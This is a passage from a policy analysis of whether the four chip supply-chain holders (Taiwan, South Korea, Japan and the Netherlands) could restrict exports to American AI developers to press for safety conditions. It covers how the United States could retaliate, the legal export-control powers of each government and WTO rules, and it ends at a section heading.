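South Korean chipmakers had enough stock to last between a few weeks and three months. They searched for other suppliers, and the government offered money for domestic production. Japan approved the first photoresist shipment in early August, and neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had to halt production for long. Japan delayed exports but did not ban them, so the case is better evidence of how buyers respond to a threatened shortage than of how they would cope with a real one.

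South Korean chipmakers quickly found domestic replacements for Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Soulbrain increased its output of the high-purity liquid within months, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in June 2020. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by almost 90% between 2018 and 2022, and Japanese producers lost sales they did not recover when relations improved.

Photoresist was much harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from around 93% in 2018 to 77% in 2022. Much of the difference came from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR makes EUV photoresist in a joint venture, so Korean buyers still relied on a Japanese company. To stop American buyers from getting around a supply cut in the same way, the Japanese government would have to control what Japanese firms produce abroad, including the output of Inpria, a photoresist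 company in Oregon that JSR owns.

The controls did not produce a quick political result. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. Japan eased its rules on photoresist in December 2019, but the dispute lasted until March 2023. That month, a new South Korean government proposed to pay the labourers from a domestic fund, and Japan lifted the controls. By then one of the three materials had lost most of its value as leverage.

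American buyers would have more money and political support than South Korea had in 2019, so they might adapt faster. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes complete self-sufficiency as unrealistic for the American chip industry, but recommends approving second suppliers in advance, investing in extra capacity and keeping strategic reserves of minerals. The paper focuses on Chinese leverage, but approved second suppliers for chemicals would also reduce Japanese leverage, though not Dutch leverage.

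### Which cuts would hurt before the supplier gave in

Leaving American retaliation aside, Taiwan could hurt American developers before its own losses forced it to stop. Suppose Taiwan held all finished AI processors for three months. Data centres would begin to run short within one to three months. The gap in deliveries would start later than the hold but last as long, so computing power would fall as much as 21% below trend. TSMC has enough cash to get through the hold, and it could sell most of the held chips afterwards. A one-month hold would leave computing power only about 7% below trend, which a developer might accept in order to release a model early.

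A Korean cut could also work, but the government would need more patience. For two to five months, SK Hynix and Samsung would lose sales while American data centres ran normally. Both companies can afford this. The greater danger is that Seoul would give in before it saw any result. Seoul would do better to hold shipments than to close production lines, because selling stored HBM later would be easier than making up lost production.

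Japan could wait longest, since it would lose few sales. But TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would have idle factories before their American customers ran out of chips, and the Taiwanese and South Korean governments would press Japan to end the cut unless they had agreed to it beforehand. The 2019 case suggests that photoresist would be a better choice for Japan than chemicals that others can learn to make within a year.

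Withholding new Dutch machines would work too slowly for any demand that needs an answer within months. Investors might sell shares in Nvidia and TSMC on the day of the announcement, which would put some pressure on Washington, but chips would keep arriving. If the Netherlands stopped delivering the machines in January 2027, ASML would lose EUV sales throughout the year, while American data centres would, until early 2028, still receive nearly all the chips they had expected.

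## What Washington could withhold in return: defence, trade and subsidies

A Taiwanese hold on AI processors would be much harder to sustain if American arms deliveries to the island stopped in the same week. All four holders rely on American security commitments and have trade deals with Washington that limit the tariffs on their goods, the Netherlands through the EU. The United States could use either against a holder, although some of these measures would also hurt Americans.

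### The tariff powers that survived the courts

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an economic emergency law. It was one of two federal court rulings that year that cut back the tariff programme, according to *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026). The administration has been rebuilding the programme on two older laws. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows duties against foreign practices that burden American commerce, once the US Trade Representative (USTR) has investigated them.

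Trump has already used Section 232 to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempting those bound for American data centres. The January 2026 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), also raised the possibility of a second phase of "significant" tariffs on all chips, chipmaking machines and products that contain chips, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that companies producing in the United States would pay no chip duties and that others should expect to pay them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

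Section 301 now covers much of the remaining trade. Since 24 July Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have been among 60 economies facing duties of 10% to 12.5% for failing to ban goods made with forced labour, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*. In November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including all three and the EU, had unfairly built up too much manufacturing capacity. It proposed headline tariffs of 20% to 40%, but capped the rate at 15% for the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because of their trade deals, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap for Korea* (2026). These proposed duties cannot start before a hearing on 25 January 2027. They exclude chips and cars, which fall under Section 232, as 안 (2026) explains in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

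Washington could retaliate quickly, because the overcapacity investigation has already produced findings against every holder and the Section 232 investigation of chips is complete. The president could withdraw a country's 15% cap or widen the chip tariff. A new Section 301 case might take too long to matter in a three-month dispute, since the overcapacity one took eight months. A court might object to the use of an overcapacity finding to punish a country in a dispute over AI, but its ruling could easily come after the dispute had ended.

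Tariffs on AI chips would be a poor response to a supply cut, because American buyers would pay them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in June that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. According to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026), about $450 billion of planned computing capacity would be cancelled, delayed or built abroad. The trade group's members include companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate may be high. Still, a government trying to relieve a chip shortage would have little reason to tax the chips that arrived, and would do better to tax the supplier country's cars, machinery or food.

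### The Netherlands: an alliance and a customs union

The United States' defence commitment to the Netherlands comes from Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an armed attack on one NATO member as an attack on all. Each ally then takes the action it "deems necessary", so the treaty does not oblige the United States to send troops. But a president would find it hard to leave NATO, because a 2023 US law forbids withdrawal without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

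Russia is the main threat to the Netherlands, but several other NATO members lie between the two countries. The United States keeps only a few hundred troops in the Netherlands. Analysts widely believe that it also stores nuclear bombs at Volkel air base for Dutch F-35 fighters to drop in a war. The Dutch depend on American companies for the F-35's software and spare parts, and for interceptors for their Patriot air-defence batteries. Delays in supplying any of these would weaken Dutch defences, especially while European armies are competing for the same weapons. The Netherlands would still have 30 other NATO allies, two of which have their own nuclear weapons.

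The EU sets trade policy for the Netherlands. Its 2025 deal with Washington capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, including any Section 232 tariff on chips. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security rules with American ones. The United States can still single out Dutch goods for tariffs, as Trump's threats over Greenland in January 2026 showed. But Dutch goods exports to the United States are worth only about 3% of the Netherlands' GDP, and the country buys far more American goods than it sells to the United States.

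A tariff on ASML's machines would mostly hurt Washington's own plans. A 25% tariff on everything ASML sells in the United States would come to about €1 billion a year at 2025 sales, and much of it would fall on the chip factories the administration wants built. ASML also has little American subsidy to lose. The Commerce Department has instead backed a possible substitute for one of ASML's components, agreeing in principle in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines. xLight wants its source to work with ASML's machines, so for now the investment does more to connect the Dutch and American industries than to separate them.

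The Dutch still face a more serious danger within the chip trade, where Washington can block ASML's supply of American parts and the MATCH Act would restrict the company's sales to China.

### Japan: bases that both countries need

Under the US–Japan security treaty of 1960, each country would "act to meet the common danger" if anyone attacked territory under Japanese administration. In return, American forces can use bases in Japan. Either government can end the treaty with a year's notice. The United States has about 55,000 troops in Japan, more than in any other foreign country, and keeps there the only American aircraft carrier based abroad.

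Japan has no nuclear weapons and faces three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, North Korea and Russia. Until enough Japanese missiles are ready, its plan to strike back at enemy missile bases depends on American Tomahawk cruise missiles, of which it has ordered 400. Washington could slow those deliveries, share less intelligence or demand that Japan pay more for the American bases it hosts. A large troop withdrawal would be much less attractive to Washington, because the United States would need those bases in a war over Taiwan.

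Japan is more exposed on trade. In a 2025 deal, the United States cut its tariff on Japanese cars from 27.5% to 15% and promised to treat Japanese chips and chipmaking equipment as well as any other partner's. In exchange, Japan agreed to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States. The first is a $33 billion gas-fired power complex in Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will operate, according to the Commerce Department's *Fact sheets*. The American president chooses the projects, and Washington may raise its tariffs if Japan declines to fund one. The deal therefore already gives Washington a penalty it could use in an unrelated dispute.

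Cutting off photoresist supplies would cost Japan little only if Washington kept the dispute within the chip trade. Washington could also restore the old tariff rate on Japanese cars, which is 12.5 percentage points higher. Japan exported about ¥6 trillion of cars to the United States in 2024, so the increase would add about ¥750 billion a year in tariffs if exports stayed at that level. That is nearly four times the total annual sales of the photoresist maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo.

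Japanese chip suppliers receive little American public money, but Japanese investors have a lot invested in American AI. SoftBank, one of Japan's best-known companies, is among OpenAI's largest shareholders. If a supply cut slowed OpenAI's growth, SoftBank would share the loss and would presumably complain to the Japanese government.

### South Korea: a treaty, a tariff and factories in China

Like the treaty with Japan, South Korea's 1953 mutual defence treaty with the United States promises action against a common danger and can end after a year's notice. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in the country. An American general leads the combined command that would direct most South Korean forces in a war, so a rift could disrupt how the two armies fight together as well as reduce the number of soldiers available.

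North Korea has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. South Korea has strong conventional forces and a large arms industry, but it depends on the American promise of nuclear retaliation. Congress has made it harder to punish South Korea by withdrawing troops. The defence law for 2026 restricts spending on any cut to American forces there below 28,500 troops unless the administration certifies that the cut serves American interests. A president can still question in public whether the troops should stay.

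Under the trade deal set out in November 2025, the United States lowered its tariff on South Korean cars to 15% in return for $350 billion of investment: $200 billion in cash, paid at no more than $20 billion a year, and $150 billion for shipbuilding. Washington also promised South Korea terms on chips no worse than those it gives any country whose chip trade is at least as large as South Korea's, which in practice means Taiwan. The deal also included American support for South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, so a dispute over memory chips could put at risk a military project that Seoul has wanted for decades.

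Washington needs little provocation to threaten tariffs. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the Korean tariff back to 25% because the National Assembly had not yet passed the law that the investments required. South Korea exports about $30 billion of cars a year to the United States, so 10 extra percentage points would cost about $3 billion. SK Hynix alone earned around 15 times as much in the second quarter of 2026. The country could afford the tariff, but the cost would fall on carmakers and their workers, who gain little from the memory boom and would want the government to settle.

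The pressure on the memory makers has grown in recent weeks. Trump said in early December that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). USTR found South Korea's memory industry too concentrated, with two companies holding more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. That market share makes South Korea a holder, and USTR treats it as grounds for a tariff.

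SK Hynix and Samsung also run large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission to import it with licences that it must renew each year. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has now scrapped its planned New York investment because Washington had still not approved the American machines for the Dalian plant. If Seoul held back HBM, the United States could refuse to renew the licences. The factories in China make ordinary memory rather than the latest HBM, so American AI developers would not immediately feel the loss, although memory prices would rise everywhere.

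The subsidies are trivial by comparison. Under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip factories, the Commerce Department awarded SK Hynix up to $458 million for its Indiana packaging plant. The company has recently made about that much profit each day.

### Taiwan: arms sales without a treaty

Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States. It had one from 1955, but President Jimmy Carter gave notice in December 1978, when Washington recognised the government in Beijing, and the treaty lapsed a year later. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which replaced it, commits the United States to sell Taiwan enough arms for its self-defence and to keep the capacity to resist force against the island, but leaves open whether American forces would fight.

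Taiwan faces the most direct threat of the four. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. It could also try to blockade Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas. The United States approved arms sales worth about $11 billion in December 2025, including rocket launchers, howitzers and drones. Billions of dollars of earlier orders are still undelivered. Few other governments will sell Taiwan major weapons, for fear of angering China.

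An American president could punish Taipei without cancelling anything. Saying that Taiwan had become an unreliable partner, or pausing the review of the next arms package, would lead Beijing to reassess the chance of American intervention. The other three holders would also worry about such signals, but none of them has an adversary with a standing plan to absorb the whole country.

Taiwan exported $198 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, 78% more than the year before, and ran a $150 billion trade surplus, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. Those exports equal more than a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, but Washington could do less with tariffs than that share suggests, because AI servers, chips and other electronics drove most of the increase, and American technology companies need them. Taiwan's makers of machine tools,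 bicycles and plastics are easier targets. Some Taiwanese goods already face the 10% forced-labour duty, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026).

The United States and Taiwan settled the terms for chips in January 2026. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026). A broader trade agreement followed in February. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says that Taiwan will get preferential treatment in any Section 232 action on chips, taking into account Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment" with the United States. Cutting supply to American companies would undermine the stated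 reason for that treatment.

Taiwan also promised to maintain robust export controls, work more closely with Washington on them, and adopt further measures against the diversion of advanced chips, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). American negotiators wanted these commitments to keep chips from China. Taiwan would find it awkward to use the same licensing system against the United States, its partner in the agreement.

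Taiwan's duty-free quotas and exemptions were still under negotiation months later. In June Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier, said Taipei had asked to settle them before any chip tariff took effect, and hoped the tariff would come as late as possible (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). While such talks continue, Washington can punish Taiwan simply by offering less.

As in South Korea, the subsidies give Washington little leverage. TSMC's CHIPS Act award for Arizona was $6.6 billion, about two weeks of its current revenue. Washington's financial interest in Intel, TSMC's American competitor, is more awkward. The government bought about 10% of Intel in August 2025, so it stands to gain as a shareholder when customers move orders from Taiwan to Intel.

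### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry protects them, an idea that the journalist Craig Addison popularised as the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The theory is that China may hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips that its factories need, and that the United States may defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too. American export controls have weakened China's reason to hesitate by denying it many of TSMC's best products. A dispute over safety conditions would put America's reason to defend Taiwan at risk.

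The American motive can be written as a simple sum. Let D be the damage to the United States from losing Taiwan's chips, r the chance that a defended Taiwan would keep supplying them, and C the harm if China captured the factories or the people who run them. Then:

chip motive for defending Taiwan = r × D + C

A supply cut would lower r. If Washington thought Taipei might withhold chips over an American company's behaviour, defending the island would no longer guarantee the supply. The cut would leave C almost unchanged, since no American government would want China to control TSMC, even during a dispute with Taipei. A short hold with a clear end point might therefore do limited damage to the shield. For example, if r fell from 95% to 85%, the first term would shrink by about a tenth.

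The larger effect would come later, through D. A supply cut would give American officials and customers a new reason to move production out of Taiwan, and each factory that moved would reduce the damage from losing the island's output. A lower D would weaken the shield, because the United States would have less reason to protect Taiwan. It would also weaken the threat of another cut, which would do less harm to the United States.

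Washington is already trying to lower D. Lutnick wants to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States and says the aim is to become self-sufficient. The duty-free quotas in the January deal support that aim. According to Supply Chain Dive, a Taiwanese company building an American plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished.

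Suppose a company plans an American plant that will make 20,000 wafers a month. During construction it could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free. After completion the allowance would fall to 30,000, but the plant's output would keep the total at 50,000, with 40% made in the United States. Lutnick's target is also 40%, but of Taiwan's whole industry rather than of one company's American sales. To import more chips from Taiwan duty-free, the company would have to start another American plant.

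Taiwanese officials have resisted. Cheng called Lutnick's goal unrealistic and said that the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen first in Taiwan. Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council, said that Taiwan would not let its chip industry be "hollowed out". The amount that TSMC has promised to spend in Arizona is also unclear. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported on 4 December that the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had added $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion. On the same day, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (Focal News, 2026) reported that TSMC had confirmed only the earlier total of $265 billion.

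Taiwan's chip industry may matter less to American policy than many Taiwanese think. The United States protected Taiwan for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and it has other reasons to do so. Taiwan's position between Japan and the Philippines restricts the Chinese navy, and abandoning the island would alarm America's other allies in Asia. These reasons would remain even if Taiwan cut off chip supplies or lost its factories. But a Taiwanese president could not be sure how much weight an American president gave them, and Taiwan could lose its independence if its president misjudged this.

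### New Zealand's lost guarantee

The United States has withdrawn a security guarantee from a democratic ally over a disagreement about dangerous technology. New Zealand belonged to ANZUS, a 1951 treaty with Australia and the United States. In 1984 its voters elected David Lange's Labour Party, which had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy refused on principle to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

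In early 1985 Washington asked New Zealand to accept a visit from the *Buchanan*, an ageing destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons. New Zealand refused because it could not be sure that the ship had none on board. The United States soon cancelled joint exercises and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 George Shultz, the secretary of state, announced that the United States was suspending its security obligations to New Zealand under the treaty.

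New Zealand kept its policy. Parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987, voters re-elected Labour the same year, and the opposition National Party accepted the ban in 1990. The United States did not add trade sanctions. Military cooperation recovered slowly, and an American warship visited again in 2016 under New Zealand's rules, but Washington never formally restored the guarantee.

The case shows that a small ally can lose American protection over a matter of principle without collapsing politically at home. Outside pressure may have strengthened support for the policy. The ban was easy to explain to voters because it concerned what could enter their harbours. A government that demanded safety tests might win similar support if people saw untested AI as a danger to them.

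New Zealand's geography made its choice much less risky than it would be for the holders. No hostile power could easily reach it, and Australia remained an ally of both countries. The policy also succeeded as soon as New Zealand refused a ship. A safety condition would succeed only if American companies or the American government changed their behaviour, and New Zealand did not persuade Washington to change its policy on nuclear ships. The United States lost little more than a port of call, whereas a chip shortage would give it a strong reason to keep adding penalties. The Reagan administration also kept trade out of the dispute, but Trump has repeatedly used tariffs in disputes unrelated to trade.

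Two of the holders, South Korea and Taiwan, have given in to American pressure in cases closer to this one. In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for nuclear weapons. American officials warned that the purchase would put the whole relationship at risk, including security ties, and Seoul cancelled it in 1976. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1988, when a senior scientist defected and Washington made the government shut down the programme's main reactor. Both governments believed the programmes mattered for their survival but thought American support mattered more. The two countries are richer and more democratic now, but they still face the enemies that made them need that support.

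### What retaliation would cost Washington

American officials would have reasons to limit the punishment. The United States could hardly defend Taiwan without bases in Japan, and it wants South Korean shipyards to help rebuild its navy. It also needs the Dutch and the Japanese to withhold chipmaking machines from China. A serious break with any of these countries would help Beijing, which is looking for such openings. When Washington obstructed SK Hynix's plans in Dalian, the state-run *Global Times* urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, as Lee recounts in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*.

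Tariffs on allies can also work against American aims. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the duties proposed in November will hurt American efforts to deal with the world's excess manufacturing capacity. Trump's tariffs are also unpopular at home, and 62% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll after the November midterm elections supported efforts to repeal them.

The harm to the United States itself makes the most extreme measures unlikely, such as ending a treaty or pulling all troops out of Japan, but it is less likely to deter small ones. Washington could delay a missile shipment, cancel an exercise or raise the tariff on one country's cars with little harm to itself, and reverse the step as soon as suppliers began shipping chips. It has also been willing to accept considerable harm. The administration proposed its new tariffs on allies within weeks of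 losing the midterms.

A second reply is that allies now have less to lose because American guarantees have become less reliable. A government that puts the chance of American help in a war at 90% would lose a great deal if that help disappeared. At 40%, it would lose less than half as much. Trade deals also look less reliable. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all promised large investments and still faced new duties in July 2026, so a government may reasonably ask what it would gain from further obedience.

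This reply has some force for trade, though the deals have so far kept the proposed overcapacity duties at 15%, well below the headline rates. It is weaker for defence. Even a 40% chance that the United States would fight may be enough to deter an attack, and an ally that lost this protection could not quickly replace it. Doubt about a guarantee can also make a government more careful not to offend the United States. The holders promised large investments while American officials were openly questioning the value of alliances, which suggests that doubt has mostly made them more careful so far.

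### Which holder is most exposed

The table ranks the four by their exposure to retaliation outside the chip trade, starting with the most exposed. Export shares are rounded and cover goods in 2025.

| Holder | American commitment | US troops in the country | Exports to the US as a share of GDP | Most damaging likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Arms sales under a 1979 law, with no duty to fight | No bases, a small number of trainers | About 22% | Delayed arms and public doubt about American help |
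| South Korea | Treaty of 1953 | About 28,500 | About 7% | Doubt about troops and nuclear protection, higher car tariffs, refused licences for factories in China |
| Japan | Treaty of 1960 | About 55,000 | About 3% | Higher car tariffs, delayed missiles |
| Netherlands | NATO | A few hundred | About 3% | Tariffs on Dutch goods, delayed weapons and spare parts |

Taiwan is the most exposed supplier because Washington's legal commitment to defend it is the weakest and the danger it faces is the greatest. It would still rank first if Washington imposed no tariffs. Its trade share matters less to the ranking than it seems to, since Americans need most of what it sells.

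South Korea is more exposed than Japan because it borders a hostile nuclear-armed state and because Washington would depend less on bases there in a conflict with China. South Korean chipmakers also need American permission to keep their factories in China up to date. The gap is fairly small, and Japan would be more exposed if the dispute were only about car tariffs, since it sells more cars to the United States.

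The Netherlands is the least exposed to American retaliation because it has other allies, its enemy is distant and it has the EU's market behind it. Within the chip trade, however, the Dutch are unusually vulnerable because ASML needs American parts. The suppliers that could slow American developers soonest, above all Taiwan, also have the most to fear from retaliation. The Dutch could best withstand tariffs and delayed weapons, but they would have to do so for about a year before a halt in new machines slowed American developers.

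## Whether the four governments have the legal power and the wish

A government ready to face American retaliation would still need the legal power to stop the exports and a reason to use it. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates the authority to control exports from the capacity to enforce the controls and the will to act. The report is about sales to China, but a supply cut against American buyers would rely on the same laws. The report finds that most allied governments can require export licences for additional goods on their own. None has a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so they have little control over goods after export.

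### The Netherlands and the EU

The European Union (2021) regulates exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses, but leaves licensing to the exporter's home country. The Dutch trade minister therefore decides on ASML's licences. Another member state can ask the Dutch to refuse a licence that would harm its own security, but the request is generally not binding.

The minister has to weigh all relevant considerations, including foreign and security policy, the intended use of the goods and the risk that they will end up with someone else. The minister can also suspend or revoke an existing licence. A member state can require a licence even for goods that are not on the EU's control list, for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Dutch did for ASML's DUV machines in 2023. EU judges read "public security" broadly. In *Werner* (1995), a case about exporting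 a German furnace to Libya, the Court of Justice accepted that a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations could affect its security.

In principle, the minister could therefore consider a friendly buyer's AI safety practices. If tests suggested that the next American models would help terrorists make biological weapons, the minister could call this a threat to Dutch public security. Refusing TSMC a machine on that ground would be harder to justify. Restrictions must be proportionate, and a court would ask how withholding a machine that also prints phone chips would make an American company's model safer.

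The Dutch also have more legal power over ASML's sales to Taiwan and South Korea than over its sales to the United States. EUV machines are on the EU's export control list, but a standing EU authorisation lets exporters ship most listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States, without an individual licence. Dutch officials can bar a company from using this authorisation only if they reasonably suspect that the company cannot comply with the rules. The EU's controls on technical assistance cover only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and they exempt work done in the United States, so the Dutch government would probably need new legislation to order ASML's engineers out of an American factory.

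An individual licence normally requires a statement of how the buyer will use the goods. TSMC could make promises in that statement, but the regulation gives the Dutch no authority over Nvidia or a hyperscaler further down the supply chain. If TSMC broke its promise, the main penalty would be being refused the next machine. The Dutch also cannot use export law to blacklist an American company. CSIS notes that EU members need sanctions for that, which require a unanimous vote.

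EU law would also limit how coalition members could punish each other. If the Netherlands made a separate deal with Washington, Germany probably could not retaliate by stopping Zeiss from sending mirrors to ASML. The regulation allows controls on most transfers within the EU only if the goods will then leave the EU without further processing, but ASML builds the mirrors into its machines.

### Japan and South Korea

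Japan's *Cabinet Order on Export Trade Control* (1949) specifies which goods need export permission and for which destinations. The economy ministry, METI, decides on applications. Japan can act alone when it considers an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security", and it used this ground in 2023 to control 23 types of chipmaking equipment. But a summary of Japanese law from UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, describes the purpose of Japan's export control act as the "minimum necessary" control over free trade.

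Japanese judges have held the government to the purposes stated in its export control law. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court found that officials had unlawfully refused to let exporters send goods to an industrial exhibition in China, because the law then allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. The Diet, Japan's parliament, added clearer security grounds in 1987, after Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment for its submarines. The cabinet can now also restrict trade when Japan's own peace and security particularly require it, but it must ask the Diet for approval within 20 days. This route would suit a safety condition better than an ordinary licence refusal would, since the cabinet could state the AI risk openly and let the Diet judge it.

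Japan's end-use controls cover weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, so they would not apply to a developer that released an untested model. Japanese companies can also get around controls by producing abroad. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis which found that after Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production of those chemicals to their Korean subsidiaries. The move was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

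South Korea's Foreign Trade Act starts from the principle of free and fair trade, but it lets the trade ministry decide which goods need export licences. Until 2024, the ministry could list only goods that established international regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed by consensus to control. An amendment in August 2024 added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as a basis for listing goods. CSIS thinks this could cover an agreement among a smaller group of countries, such as the 2023 arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

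The amendment could matter a great deal for a coalition, because a South Korean minister acting alone would struggle to justify a licence requirement for HBM on grounds of AI safety, but might have a legal basis if the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese had agreed on the same control. A separate provision of the act allows special trade restrictions to protect human life, health and safety. The ministry could try to use it, although its drafters did not have AI models in mind.

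South Korea's end-use controls, like Japan's, mainly concern weapons. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023) also requires companies to get approval before exporting certain know-how, but it gives the government no general power over sales of finished memory chips.

### Taiwan

Of the four governments, Taiwan's has the law best suited to a safety condition. The *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) allows free export in principle but lets the government restrict it for reasons of defence, public security, health, the environment or "policy". If the government restricts trade with a whole country on national security grounds, it must submit the decision within a month for ratification by the legislature, where opposition parties have held the majority since 2024. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which administers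 the Act, could avoid that vote by holding individual shipments, because it licenses strategic high-tech goods itself.

Exporters of those goods must declare the use and the end user truthfully, and cannot change either without permission. Under the ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), exporters normally need a written assurance from the buyer or its government, and officials can demand records of where the goods ended up. Taiwan also keeps a list of foreign companies that need extra scrutiny. It added 601 names in June 2025, including the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). The trade act's article on strategic goods does not restrict such measures to hostile countries.

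The same regulations could help the Dutch enforce a condition attached to an EUV machine at TSMC. A Taiwanese importer that has given an official assurance about how it will use foreign equipment needs Taiwan's permission to change that use, and must show approval from either the exporting country's government or the original exporter. The Dutch would therefore have to make sure that ASML, as the exporter, did not approve a change by itself. The rule covers only the machine, not the chips made with it.

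Taipei would have to change its export rules before cutting supply. The regulations appear to let exporters with an approved compliance programme make many shipments to the United States and Japan without permits, so the ministry would have to remove that exemption. It might also have to add AI processors to its control list. The ministry opened a 60-day preview period when it proposed 18 additions to the list in November 2025, including advanced chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Similar notice before a supply cut would give American buyers two months to stockpile.

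Taiwan has already tried to use chips in a political dispute. In September 2025 South Africa was trying to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it out of Pretoria. Taiwan responded by announcing that most chip sales to the country would need approval, the first time it had used its chip industry this way (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move*, 2025). The controls covered 47 products and were due to start after 60 days (Li and Gorin, *Taipei Restricts Chip Exports to South Africa as Diplomatic Row Deepens*). Two days after the announcement, Taiwan suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks (Chen, *Taiwan delays South Africa chip export curbs after talks request*).

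| Holder | Who decides | Ground closest to AI safety | Power over a customer's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Trade minister | Public security, foreign and security policy | Only through promises by the machine's buyer |
| Japan | METI, using lists set by the cabinet | International peace and security | Very little outside weapons uses |
| South Korea | Trade ministry | A control agreed with other countries, or possibly human safety | Very little outside weapons uses |
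| Taiwan | Ministry of Economic Affairs, with a vote in the legislature on some country-wide measures | Public security or "policy" | Declared end users, written assurances and a list of named companies |

### World trade rules and the security exception

All four governments belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main agreement on goods, the GATT, bans most limits on exports other than taxes, including limits imposed through licences. Informal pressure can also break the rule. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan for pressing its chipmakers not to export below cost, even though the companies faced no legal penalty. A government that quietly asked TSMC or SK Hynix to delay an American order could face the same objection.

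The agreement has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A holder could invoke it for a safety condition, but would have to avoid arbitrary discrimination. Its case would be much stronger if it demanded the same tests from Chinese, European and domestic developers. In 2014, WTO judges rejected China's related defence of its rare earth export quotas as conservation, partly because Chinese users did not face comparable limits.

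Governments more often rely on the security exception. Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in areas such as military supplies, or during a war or "other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel ruled that judges can check whether such an emergency exists, and described one as armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability around a state. The risk that an American company will release a dangerous model does not obviously qualify, although an actual AI-assisted attack might.

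The United States would be in a weak position to challenge a supply cut under trade law, because it has long argued that each country judges its own security needs. In 2022 it used that argument to reject WTO rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Cases also take years, while a Taiwanese hold on processors might last three months. Trade law would therefore do little to stop a supply cut or to protect the country imposing it from retaliatory American tariffs.

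### The F-35 parts case

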